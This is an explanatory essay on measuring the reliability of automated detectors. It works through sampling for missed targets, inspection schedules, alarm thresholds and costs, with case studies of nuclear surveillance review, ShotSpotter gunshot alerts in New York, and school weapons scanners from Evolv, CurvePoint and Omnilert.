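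The diverter could also take less from each of more containers. Removing half the contents of 20 containers would provide the same 8 kg. An inspector with a perfect instrument would need 140 checks, but a crude instrument might detect a half-empty container only 30% of the time, and the inspector would then need 464. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, addresses this by combining instruments. Inspectors use a quick measurement on many items to detect large losses, and a slower, more sensitive one on a smaller sample to detect small losses.

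The IAEA commonly chooses a target detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the level of verification. In the example with 10 emptied containers, these targets require 23, 67 and 206 checks. According to the agency's glossary, the achieved probability may be lower than the target because it also depends on the instruments. With *p* = 0.8, the 206 checks give 83% instead of 90%.

If ten or more containers had been empty, inspectors would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one in a sample of 259. But a clean sample doesn't prove that the store is intact. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) likewise warns plant inspectors that sampling can show that an infestation is below some level, but never that the pest is absent.

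The same arithmetic limits searches at an airport. If ten smugglers each carried a pistol on the same day and the monitor missed all ten, staff would have to search about 2,560 of the unflagged bags for a 95% chance of finding at least one pistol. For a lone smuggler, they would have to search 95% of the unflagged bags. Staff can measure detection of a known disguise with far less effort by planting targets.

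### An opponent who knows the schedule

The formula holds wherever the opponent hides things, because the inspector chooses what to check at random. If the inspector draws 259 of 1,000 containers, each has a 25.9% chance of selection, whichever ones the opponent has emptied.

Predictable selection loses this protection. If the inspector always checks the 259 containers nearest the door, the diverter will empty ten at the back, and the inspector will have no chance of finding one. Searching every hundredth bag fails in the same way once a smuggler can count the bags.

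Random selection needs extra care when the opponent can watch the inspections. Suppose an inspector can visit a site once in a two-week period, and a thief there knows whether the visit has happened. The thief gains 1 point for a theft that nobody notices and loses 1 point for stealing while the inspector is present. If the inspector always comes in the same week, the thief steals in the other.

Tossing a coin to choose the week isn't ideal either, because an early visit leaves the rest of the period unguarded. If the thief waits until the second week, the visit will already be over half the time, for an average gain of half a point. The general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a one-third chance of visiting in the first week. The thief then gains a third of a point on average in either week, which is the lowest value the inspector can force.

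With more weeks and visits, the inspector should base each decision on how many of each remain. The inspector does even better by credibly committing to the random schedule in advance. Von Stengel shows that the inspected party then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain.

A checkpoint can avoid the problem by giving each bag a separate random chance of a search instead of setting a daily quota. Then a smuggler who has watched 100 searches can't conclude that the day's searches are over.

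Another solution is to draw the sample after the opponent can no longer change anything. At nuclear fuel factories, operators submit their records to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and IAEA inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. An operator who wants to falsify a record must therefore do so before knowing whether anyone will check it. Stored images and video make late sampling especially easy, because the auditor can choose what to review months later.

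### Estimating misses from two detectors

If a second detector watches the same traffic, its catches can indicate how many targets the monitor missed, without random searches. Suppose that in one month the monitor catches 240 weapons, sniffer dogs catch 150, and 120 of these are the same weapons. The monitor therefore caught 120 of the dogs' 150, or 80%. If the dogs' catches are typical of all weapons, the monitor's detection rate is 80% and the total is

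240 × 150 / 120 = 300

The two detectors together found 270 different weapons (240 + 150 − 120), so about 30 got past both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that a weapon missed by one detector is no harder for the other to find. If some weapons are hard for both to find, the estimate of misses is too low. Suppose 100 of 300 weapons are in sealed metal boxes, where neither the monitor nor the dogs can detect them. Of the other 200, the monitor catches 160 and the dogs catch 100, including 80 that the monitor also catches. The estimated total is 160 × 100 / 80, or 200, which omits the 100 boxed weapons. The monitor's detection rate again appears to be 80%, but the true rate is 160 / 300, or 53%.

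Similar detectors are likely to share blind spots. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that two readers of the same medical images should give highly correlated results. Results from two neural networks trained on the same X-ray library would probably be at least as correlated. A second detector that uses different physical evidence, such as smell or radiation, is a better choice, but it can still share some blind spots with the first. For a gunshot detector, the second source could be emergency calls from residents, though both may miss a shot fired in a closed basement.

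The method can also overestimate misses. If the monitor mainly finds metal and the dogs mainly find explosives, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high. When auditors suspect shared blind spots, they can still treat the estimate as a minimum, subject to chance error, but they can't use it to show that there are few misses.

### The discarded events in nuclear surveillance video

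Nuclear inspectors have begun to use learned monitors to help review surveillance footage, nearly all of which shows harmless activity. Cameras in nuclear installations record what happens between inspections, and inspectors check the footage to confirm that material moved only as declared. Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, has thousands of hours of video to review.

According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new tool cuts the number of events for focused manual review by 98%, from 700 in a six-month period to 11. The centre, the European Commission's science service, developed the tool and says it still spots everything that matters. Euratom is now introducing it at installations across the EU.

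The 98% reduction measures workload, so a tool that picked 11 events at random would achieve it too. To support the claim that nothing important was lost, someone has to examine the other 689 events. The announcement mentions a long period of testing and validation with inspectors, but it gives no detection rate, number of test events or result from a random check of discarded events. The tests may well have been thorough, and some results may be confidential, but the public has no basis for judging the claim.

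Earlier publications about similar tools don't fill the gap. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, reported a mean average precision of 92.9% for locating spent-fuel casks, the heavy containers for used reactor fuel, in 475 surveillance images. This score combines missed casks with false detections, and it applies to single images rather than whole events. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, described a later IAEA system as far more accurate than the usual motion-detection software. That comparison helps an inspector choose between the two, but it doesn't show how many cask movements either one missed.

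The way developers train these tools makes local checks more important. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) proposes that inspectors label small amounts of video and tune the models themselves, because the footage is too sensitive to send to outside labellers and the relevant activities vary greatly between types of facility. A good result at one plant may then be weak evidence that a model tuned for another will work well. An activity that no inspector thought to label may also be missing from both the training data and the test.

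Discovery sampling shows what an audit of the 689 discarded events would cost. Assuming that a reviewer recognises every relevant event, these are the samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

| Relevant events among the 689 discarded | Events to review | Total with the 11 flagged events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 179 | 190 |
| 3 | 436 | 447 |
| 1 | 655 | 666 |

Guarding against ten missed events would still save 73% of the original work, but guarding against a single one would remove nearly all of the saving. The last row matters because one undeclared cask movement could be serious.

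Inspectors could review fewer events at each site by pooling results across sites. If 30 sites with similar numbers of events each reviewed 100 discarded events and found nothing relevant, inspectors could be 95% confident that the sites averaged at most about 0.7 misses each in six months. But an average could hide one badly tuned model, so each site would still need some checks of its own, and more of them after any change to its model.

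The audit should also include footage from outside the original 700 events. If motion-detection software produced those events, as is usual, a movement too slow to trigger it would be absent from both the 11 flagged events and the 689 discarded ones. Reviewing a few randomly chosen hours of raw video would test for this. The archive probably contains no real diversions, so inspectors would also need to plant staged ones as targets.

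The Joint Research Centre emphasises that inspectors keep full control over the review's outcome. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a workshop with outside experts, recommends human validation and quality control of AI outputs throughout their use. Neither safeguard protects against misses if people examine only what the tool flags. An inspector who reviews the 11 flagged events can correct every false alarm but can't restore an event that the tool discarded. Quality control therefore has to include reviewing a random sample of the discarded events, drawn after the cameras have recorded them and without the plant operator knowing which ones inspectors will review.

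## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

Tests and audits give an operator the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at each threshold. Which threshold to use depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Let C_miss be the extra cost of letting a target through instead of catching it, and C_false the cost of stopping a harmless input. If a bag contains a target with probability *p*, letting it pass costs *p* × C_miss on average and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when

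(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should search any bag whose chance of containing a weapon is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That includes a bag that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. The cut-off depends only on this ratio, so whoever sets it doesn't have to put a price on a life, but does have to decide how many needless searches are worth making to catch one more weapon.

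The rule assumes that staff find every target the monitor flags. If they find only a share *q*, flagging a target saves *q* × C_miss on average instead of C_miss, and the cut-off rises to C_false / (C_false + *q* × C_miss). If staff find half of the flagged targets, the cut-off doubles to 0.2%, so fewer alarms are worth raising.

### Comparing thresholds

An operator often knows the false alarm and miss rates at a few thresholds but not the probability for each bag. The table shows the total daily cost at a checkpoint that screens 10,000 objects, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 1,000. The rates are hypothetical, and the costs are rounded to the nearest ten.

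| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost with 1 target a day | Cost with 10 | Cost with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 310 | 3,010 | 30,010 |
| 90% | 1% | **200** | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 95% | 5% | 550 | **1,000** | 5,500 |
| 98% | 15% | 1,520 | 1,700 | **3,490** |

With ten targets a day, moving from the second row to the third adds 400 false alarms and catches another 0.5 weapons, which are worth 500 false alarms. The next step adds 1,000 false alarms and catches another 0.3 weapons, which are worth 300. Fewer than 2% of alarms are real at the best setting, so low precision alone doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. The operator has to check how many of the extra alarms from a lower threshold are real.

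The best row changes from column to column because the probability that a bag contains a target depends on the base rate as well as on the image. With *b* for the base rate, the rule says to flag a bag when

likelihood ratio > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a given score is for a target than for a harmless input. With 10 targets among 10,000 objects, the ratio has to exceed 1 to justify an alarm. With 1 target among 10,000, it has to exceed 10, and with 100 targets, 0.1 is enough.

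### Scores that are not probabilities

A score can stand in for *p* only if it is calibrated, which means that among all bags with a score of 0.1%, about 1 in 1,000 contains a target. Raw scores often fail this test because of the mix of images in training. Suppose developers trained a model on equal numbers of images with and without weapons, and its scores are calibrated for that mix. A score of 50% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. At a checkpoint with a base rate of 0.1%, the true probability is only 0.1%, right at the cut-off. The correction is

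true odds = odds given by the score × *b* / (1 − *b*)

A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a true probability of about 0.9% after correction. An operator who applied the 0.1% cut-off to the uncorrected scores would flag nearly every bag.

Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data. If staff search 10,000 bags with corrected scores near 0.1% and find the expected 10 weapons, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. That is an error of up to a factor of two, but most operators' guesses about the cost ratio are probably further off.

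### When the opponent changes the base rate

Smugglers decide how many weapons arrive. If an operator picks the third row of the table expecting ten weapons a day and 100 arrive, the cost is 5,500, compared with 3,490 for the fourth row. The threshold may also affect the base rate. Strict screening can discourage people from bringing weapons, and if the operator then relaxes it because few turn up, people may start bringing them again.

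A new disguise can make low-scoring bags more likely to contain weapons. In the audit example, the checkpoint let through 7,500 low-scoring bags a day, with about one weapon a month among them, so the probability that any one bag held a weapon was far below the cut-off. If smugglers start getting ten disguised pistols a day into that group, the probability rises to 0.13%. The cost rule would then require staff to search every low-scoring bag, even though no score had changed.

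### Counting the cost of a false alarm

Staff time is the easiest cost to measure. Delay is harder to measure because it affects everyone in the queue and doesn't rise in proportion to the number of alarms. Suppose 20 students arrive at a school entrance each minute and staff can check four bags a minute. A false-alarm rate of 10% or 15% causes little waiting. At 30%, six students a minute need a check, so the queue grows by two a minute and 60 students are waiting after half an hour. Once the queue starts to grow like this, C_false is no longer a fixed number.

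In April 2026, a trial of weapon detectors at two high schools in Pinellas County, Florida, drew complaints about long lines and false alarms from laptops, scissors and metal water bottles. The district stopped the trial after 10 days. A parent quoted in FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program after long lines* said students had to wait outside the school instead of being safe inside, and some stopped bringing their school computers. The superintendent, however, said the trial ended when it did to avoid disrupting exams. According to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system*, the district concluded that it needed more trained staff and was not considering a large rollout.

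The harm to a person wrongly stopped depends on what happens after the alarm. A bag check takes a moment, but police in Baltimore County drew guns on four teenagers after camera software mistook a bag of chips for a gun, according to a lawsuit (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). Repeated alarms can also affect a whole neighbourhood. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that gunshot alerts can change how officers interact with residents (Chicago Sun-Times, *Lightfoot administration quietly renewed ShotSpotter contract that Johnson has vowed to cancel*).

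The same alarm may justify searching a bag but not sending armed police, so each response needs its own threshold. If a missed gun is 100,000 times as bad as a needless bag search, a search is worthwhile whenever the probability of a gun is above 0.001%. If sending armed police to the wrong teenager is 2,000 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold for calling them is 2,000 / 102,000, or about 2%.

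### Alarm fatigue

People who have checked hundreds of false alarms may check the next alarm less carefully or ignore it. This is called alarm fatigue, and it causes people to miss objects that the monitor correctly flagged. At the checkpoint with ten weapons a day, suppose staff find 95% of flagged weapons when they handle about 110 alarms a day, but only 85% when they handle about 510. At the 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flags 9 weapons and staff would catch 95% of them, or about 8.6. At the 5% rate, the monitor flags 9.5 but staff would catch only about 8.1. The lower threshold, which looked better in the table, would therefore let more weapons through.

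The evidence from these deployments is thin and mixed. In Pinellas County, students said that the detectors were sometimes turned off to keep the lines moving. A detector that is off catches nothing, so this is an extreme form of the effect, though pressure from the queue may explain it better than tired staff. New York's police seem to have kept responding to gunshot alerts, even though only 13% of those in June 2023 were confirmed as shootings, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. Officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for emergency calls about outdoor shots, and spent about half an hour on each alert they couldn't confirm. But arriving quickly doesn't prove that they searched carefully.

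An operator can measure the effect with planted targets. Staff would work at one threshold in some randomly chosen weeks and at a lower one in others, and the tester would compare how many of the flagged targets staff found at each threshold.

### A month of gunshot alerts in New York

The New York figures come from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that the company SoundThinking sells to police forces. According to *ShotSpotter* (2026), the NYPD's policy on the system, at least three sensors must pick up a sharp, sudden sound before the system sends a short recording to the company's review centre. Analysts there decide whether the sound could be gunfire, and if so, police get an alert. The monitor here is the software and the analysts together.

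The comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, matched the alerts from June 2023 with police records of what officers found.

| Outcome | Alerts | Share | Average time at the scene | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | – | – |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411.2 hours |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 15.7 hours |
| **All** | **940** | | | **426.9 hours** |

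The 426.9 hours are based on one officer answering each alert, and the total doubles if two went. It also excludes travel, which adds about 41 hours for the 818 unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, at an average of 3 minutes from dispatch to arrival. Excluding travel, police spent 3.5 hours at the scenes of these alerts for each shooting they confirmed, or 7 hours if officers worked in pairs.

The police department objected that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. Officers confirm a shooting if they find evidence such as shell casings, a gun, video, a victim or a witness. SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller’s Report* points out that shooters leave the scene and often pick up their casings. The police also argued that evidence may surface later, but they don't track whether it does.

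The objection is sound, and it means that precision could be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was gunfire ((122 + 771) / 940). Even the 13% is not a strict minimum, because an emergency call reporting a shooting also counts as confirmation, and callers can mistake fireworks for shots too. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Brad Lander, then the comptroller, said that the system sends officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time, which is a stronger claim than the audit data support. To narrow the range, the city could investigate a random sample of unconfirmed alerts much more thoroughly, with a daylight search for casings and a review of nearby cameras.

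Even if only 13% of alerts are confirmed as shootings, the alerts might be worthwhile. There were 6.7 other alerts for each confirmed shooting, so an average alert is worth answering if missing a shooting is at least 6.7 times as bad as a wasted visit. Many people would readily accept that ratio when someone may be bleeding.

But C_miss is the extra harm from not having the alert, and police often hear about a shooting anyway. Someone also called the emergency line about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings. For those, the alert mostly helped police arrive sooner, by an average of 1 minute 38 seconds. The department says the gain is larger because callers hesitate before they dial, but neither it nor the auditors can measure that delay. Nobody called about the other 33 shootings. If only the alerts for those 33 counted as useful, there would be 25 other alerts for each useful one. The case for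 the system would then depend on how often a victim is found in time because of an alert, which the audit doesn't measure.

### A contract that counts every alert as a success

Since March 2022, New York has judged the system by this formula:

performance = published / (published + missed + false negatives)

Published incidents are the alerts sent to police. Missed incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings in the covered area that the sensors didn't detect, and false negatives are shootings that the software or the analysts dismissed as something else. If performance in a borough falls below the 90% target in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

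This measure resembles the detection rate, but it counts all alerts instead of only hits. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives, so its performance was 105 / 135, or 78%. If the company had sent another 165 false alerts that month, all caused by cars backfiring, performance would have risen to 270 / 300, or 90%, which was exactly the target.

Estimating the real detection rate requires removing false alarms from both the numerator and the denominator. In the months the auditors sampled, between 8% and 20% of alerts led to confirmed shootings. If those shares held for Manhattan's 105 alerts, there would be 8.4 to 21 hits against 30 misses, a detection rate of 22% to 41%. This range is only an illustration, because the shares are citywide and come from other months.

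Even if every alert were real gunfire, the 78% detection rate would still be too high, because the misses are also undercounted. The city learns of a miss only when a caller or a patrol reports the shooting. In its announcement of the contract renewal, SoundThinking (2025) cites research that more than 80% of gunfire can go unreported. If callers and patrols reported only a fifth of the shootings that the system missed, the 30 known misses would imply 150 in total, and the detection rate would be 105 / 255, or 41%. This is also an illustration, but it uses the assumptions most favourable to the company's alerts and the figure the company cites for unreported gunfire.

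SoundThinking calls the contract measure an "accuracy rate" and reports an average of 94% for 2024. The formula doesn't measure the share of alerts that are correct, though a reader would naturally take the figure to mean that 94% of them are.

The comptroller's office said that the contract has no penalties for false alarms and gives the company a strong incentive to report too much. SoundThinking replied that it was wholly incorrect to say the contract lacks performance standards and penalties, but the penalties apply only to misses. In the first half of 2023, the contract scores rose above 90% in all five boroughs, while the share of confirmed alerts was 8% to 13%, lower than in the two sampled months of 2022. A lower threshold would produce this pattern, but so might the season or the sensors that the company moved and replaced in Harlem, and the audit can't separate these explanations.

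Lander suggested reducing ShotSpotter's fee if, for example, more than half of all alerts aren't confirmed as shootings, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*. That would discourage false alarms, but it would also make the company's income depend on how hard officers look for casings. Requiring half of alerts to be confirmed is also much stricter than the cost rule would be if a missed shooting is many times worse than a wasted visit. A contract could instead charge the company for both misses and false alarms, in proportion to how bad the city considers each. At $1,000 for a miss and $50 for a false alarm, the company would minimize its expected charges by sending an alert whenever the probability of gunfire exceeds 50 / 1,050, or about 5%. Someone independent would still have to check a sample of alerts and look for unreported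 misses.

New York renewed the gunshot detection system for three years at $21.8 million. Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, switched it off in his city in 2024. In November 2026 more than 72% of Chicago voters backed a return to gunshot detection, and the city council voted 43 to 7 to speed up a new contract, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. Johnson wants a trial first to show that the technology works. A trial could settle how often alerts are right, but Chicagoans might still disagree about how many wasted police visits one detected shooting is worth.

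### Weapons screening in American schools

Evolv sells walk-through gates that use AI to separate weapons from other metal objects. The company said in February 2026 that more than 1,300 school buildings use its products. In Baltimore, the gates screen 14,000 entries each morning at 27 city high schools, and about 30% trigger an alert. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that nearly all the alerts came from items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The gates found no weapons in one school year, and in the next they had found one BB gun by the time of a council hearing on the system.

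That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 at each school, and 756,000 over a school year of 180 days. If each takes 30 seconds to resolve, staff spend 6,300 hours on them. Under the cost rule, if the system finds one weapon a year, these alerts are justified only if missing that weapon is at least about 756,000 times as bad as a needless bag check. Some parents would say that missing a loaded gun is that bad, but few would say the same of a BB gun.

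The schools' chief of staff told the council that the gates seem to act as a deterrent, since so few weapons are coming in. Deterrence would be a benefit that the rule leaves out, because the rule takes the base rate as given. The number of weapons found can't confirm deterrence, though, because a school that deters every weapon and a school whose gates miss every weapon would both report zero. Planted tests are the way to tell them apart. Deterrence also doesn't necessarily require a 30% alert rate, since students see the gate whatever its setting, and a higher threshold might discourage them just as well.

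In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of deceptively advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, the scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. School officials raised the scanners' sensitivity in response, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. At that rate, a school of 1,000 students would have about 500 needless checks each morning.

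The reaction is understandable, since a stabbing shows how much harm a miss can do, but one miss is little evidence of how many more knives the new setting would catch. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to detect more knives. The company warned that the setting would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms, and that schools might need extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and pass harmless items around the scanner by hand, which the FTC said makes the product more like a cheaper metal detector. The proposed settlement bans Evolv from misrepresenting what its products can do, including their false-alarm rates, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts.

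The same company's scanners had a much lower false-alarm rate in a trial on the New York subway. They raised 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or 4.3%, and found 12 knives and no guns, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. The scanners' settings may have differed, and students carry more laptops and metal bottles than most subway passengers. A school that relied on the subway figure would have expected about a seventh of the alerts that Baltimore gets.

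Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania shelved CurvePoint's Wi-AI detector in November 2026. The system looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. When installation began in December 2025, CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the model was 95% accurate with a false-positive rate of about 4%, according to CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*. During the trial, the system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school had hoped for 95% accuracy and that the superintendent said the system was nowhere near that. Smith blamed "environmental challenges" and said the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The district will get a refund and still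 uses its walk-through detectors.

The 95% accuracy goal was a poor one in any case, because accuracy depends mostly on the false alarm rate when targets are so rare. In a school of 1,500 students, a detector that met the goal could still wrongly stop about 75 of them every morning. If one student a month brought a weapon, staff would handle roughly 1,500 false alarms for each weapon, and the goal doesn't specify how likely the detector would be to catch it.

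## From the model's score to the whole system's reliability

Schools also run gun detectors on ordinary security cameras. For such a system to help, a gun must enter the view of a camera that runs the detector, enough of the gun must be visible, the model must flag it, a reviewer must confirm the alarm, and the response must arrive in time. The model's detection rate covers only the third step. The rate for the whole system is

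P(in view) × P(visible | in view) × P(flagged | visible) × P(confirmed | flagged) × P(in time | confirmed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to guns that got through the steps before it. Here is a hypothetical school system with a 95% model:

| Step | Rate | Guns left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In view of a camera that runs the detector | 80% | 800 |
| Enough of the gun is visible | 50% | 400 |
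| The model flags it | 95% | 380 |
| A reviewer confirms the alarm | 90% | 342 |
| The response arrives in time | 50% | 171 |

The system rate is 17%. A perfect model would raise it only to 18%, while running the detector on enough cameras to cover every gun would raise it to 21%. A response that always arrived in time would double it to 34%.

Multiplying average rates from separate reports can misstate the whole system's reliability. Suppose half the guns appear at a school's entrance and half in its cafeteria. Cameras cover every gun at the entrance, and guards there respond in time in 80% of cases. In the cafeteria, both rates are 20%. Average coverage is 60% and the average response rate is 50%, so their product is 30%. But 42% of the guns are both covered and met in time (half of 80% plus half of 4%), because guards respond in time more often where cameras cover more of the guns. Multiplying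 average coverage by the response rate among covered guns, which is 70%, gives the correct 42%.

The model's 95% also has to be measured on guns as visible as those in the field, or the tester must reweight it by visible fraction. The tester should define "visible" before the test, for example as at least 30 pixels long for at least one second. Otherwise a vendor could excuse any miss by saying afterwards that the gun was too hard to see.

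If each rate comes from its own test, the chances of error add up. With five 95% confidence bounds, there is up to a 25% chance that at least one is wrong. Multiplying five 99% lower bounds gives a lower bound on the system's rate that holds with at least 95% confidence.

### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded at least one other student and then killed himself. The school's gun detector, made by Omnilert, raised no alarm before the shooting.

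Omnilert says the software did not malfunction. In a statement to WPLN News, reported in *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said that officials had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria. That camera pointed at a different part of the room. The company believes the gun stayed hidden until the shooting, and says a person watching the video could not have seen it either. The software later flagged police officers' drawn guns on the same camera.

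The day after the shooting, the school district's spokesman gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the camera pointed elsewhere, the system failed at the first step, and running the detector on more cameras could fix the problem. If the gun was in the picture but too small, the school would need closer or sharper cameras.

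Even a camera pointed at the gunman might not have helped much. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Musa in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the software detects a visible gun in under a second and sends a picture to a person to check. In most cases an emergency response starts in less than 20 seconds. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the gunman fired ten shots within 17 seconds. If the gun stayed hidden until the shooting began, the response could well have started after the last shot. An alert at that point can still bring an ambulance sooner, so the definition of a system rate has to include what the response must be in time to do.

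Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that such detectors have practically no chance of preventing a school shooting, because most attackers take the gun out only just before they use it. His argument is strong for attacks like the one at Antioch but weaker for an intruder who walks through the corridors with a gun in hand, as happened at Nashville's Covenant School in 2023. The district's spokesman said the detector would have raised an alarm there, but nobody has tested this.

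### Two denominators for the same shooting

In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman had shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the complaint alleges that Omnilert failed to warn schools how much the detector depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility, while advertising "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". The claim could succeed even if the software worked as designed. No court has ruled on it yet.

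Both sides could be right about the facts, because they count different sets of guns. Omnilert counts only guns that were visible to a camera running its detector. By the company's account, the gunman's pistol was not, so it is neither a hit nor a miss. The police officers' guns do count, and the cafeteria camera flagged them, so that camera's record for the day looks good. Henin counts guns in the school, whether or not a camera could see them, and the system missed the one attacker's gun there.

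In the hypothetical school, the model flags 380 guns, which is 95% of the 400 visible guns but only 38% of all 1,000. The 95% is the fairer measure of the software, since the vendor doesn't decide where a school points its cameras. A school that wants to know how well it is protected needs the 38%, or better still the 17% of guns that a response reaches in time. A vendor that quotes only the 95% should also say which guns that figure excludes.

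After the shooting, the district put the detector on more cameras and added Evolv's walk-through gates in all its middle and high schools. Omnilert now recommends running its software on every eligible camera where feasible. More cameras improve the first step, but none of them can detect a gun in a backpack. The gates can detect a hidden gun, so they are more likely to help with an attack like this one.

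### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Omnilert's software also raised the false alarm that led four teenagers to sue in Baltimore County, Maryland. On 20 October 2025, they were waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School after football practice, and one of them, Taki Allen, had a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

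| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

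According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's own staff had already looked at the images and passed them on. The district's reviewers reached the opposite conclusion, and were right, within two minutes. A test of those reviewers would count this as a success, but police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, drew their guns and handcuffed Allen.

The alarm got through outside the official chain. Only the district's safety staff are supposed to decide whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts for information. But The Banner reports that 15 people received this one. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that text only after speaking to police, who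 had by then cleared the school grounds.

Each extra recipient makes this more likely. If each of the 12 recipients who did not review the alert had a 1% chance of acting on it after the cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. But if the reviewers had wrongly cancelled an alert about a real gun, the principal's call could have saved lives. Sending alerts to fewer people keeps some false alarms from reaching police but makes the reviewers' mistakes harder to correct.

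The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Using the app seems the better fix if it shows the cancellation on the picture itself, since a principal who disagrees could still object but would know that someone had checked. The inspector general also noted that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A cancellation must therefore also reach the officers on their way.

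### What the inspector general's figures leave out

The inspector general also examined how many of the software's flags led to action. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At those rates, 100,000 flagged objects would lead to 4,000 alerts to the schools, and fewer than 40 of those would require notifying the police.

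The students' lawsuit cites the investigation to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the figures don't support this, because some alerts concerned replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. An alert can also require police and still be wrong. On 7 November 2025, officers searched Parkville High School, in the same district, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. The share of alerts with a real gun could therefore be even lower than the share that required police.

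Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, because both cover only flagged objects and leave out the harmless footage that the software correctly ignored. The Banner reports thousands of alerts and 9,500 cameras. If there were 5,000 alerts and every camera ran for the full two years, the system averaged one alert per camera every 1,400 days or so. This figure sounds far better than 99% false positives, though both describe the same system. Whether so many alerts are worth checking depends on the consequences of each false alarm.

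The figures also don't measure the detection rate, since real guns in schools are so rare that a system that caught none could produce nearly the same percentages. To measure it, someone would have to check a random sample of the rejected flags, as with the discarded events in nuclear surveillance video, and run planted tests to estimate how many guns the software never flags.

### When the reviewer and the model miss the same guns

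Some schools might have a person watch the same video as the model. If each misses 10% of guns and their misses are independent, 1% of guns get past both. As with the monitor and the sniffer dogs, the share is higher if the same guns are hard for both. The Antioch shooting is an extreme case if Omnilert's account is right, because nobody could have seen the gun on that camera.

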